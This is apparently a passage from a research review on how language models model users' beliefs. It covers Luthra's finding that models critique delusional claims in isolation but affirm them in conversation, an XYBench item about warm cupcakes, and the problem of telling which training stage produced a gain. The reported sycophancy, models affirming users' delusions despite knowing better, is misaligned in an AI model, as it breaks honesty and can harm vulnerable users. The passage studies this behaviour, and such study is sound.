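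*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), a small study, found a similar pattern with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. Models, chiefly Claude Haiku 5.5, correctly criticised the users' claims when shown them in isolation, but affirmed the same claims in conversation. They had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it, as with the beliefs that language models encode but do not express. Telling a model to be honest produced some pushback, which faded within a few turns. Luthra suggests that the model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but hasn't tested this.

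It is also possible that these models understand what the user believes but misjudge what the user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose that models side with users partly because they underestimate how often people want information instead of reassurance. Researchers could use the Google framework to help distinguish the two explanations by asking the assistant separately what happened, what the user thinks happened and what the user hopes to hear.

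*XYBench*, released in November 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, contains 8,115 questions that rest on false beliefs about practical matters. In one, a user wants to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but the frosting slides because the cupcakes are too warm. To reply usefully, the model must notice the false belief and address it, so the test is functional even though the model only writes an answer.

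### Which part of training gets the credit

All of these tests are run on finished frontier models, which have learned to predict text, follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly and solve problems with checkable solutions, and often to work as agents. The score reflects all of this training together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, developers changed the amount and kind of text, the size of the networks and most of the later training. The rise on FANToM could come from any or all of better text prediction, better reasoning that happens to help with beliefs, and practice on questions of exactly this kind. It can't show whether training among other agents would have helped or was necessary.

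Riemer and colleagues compare versions of the same model before and after instruction tuning. In all three sizes of Llama 2, the tuned version predicted the opponent less accurately. It also had lower regret, though the margins of error overlap in every case. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive, since tuning moves a model away from predicting sequences and towards making decisions. But instruction tuning changes several things at once, and the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

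The result for their reasoning model is even harder to interpret. They present the model as an example of training with checkable rewards, but DeepSeek made the 32-billion-parameter version by training an existing Qwen model to imitate the outputs of a larger model that had received such training. Its low regret could come from the larger model's reinforcement learning, from the imitation or from Qwen's original training. They didn't test the Qwen model without the imitation training.

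A developer could settle such questions by saving copies of a model before and after each training stage and giving every copy the same literal and functional tests, using prompts that don't favour the copies that follow instructions best. To find out whether a gain came from something narrower, such as conversations with other agents, the developer would also have to repeat that stage with an equal amount of other training in place of those conversations.
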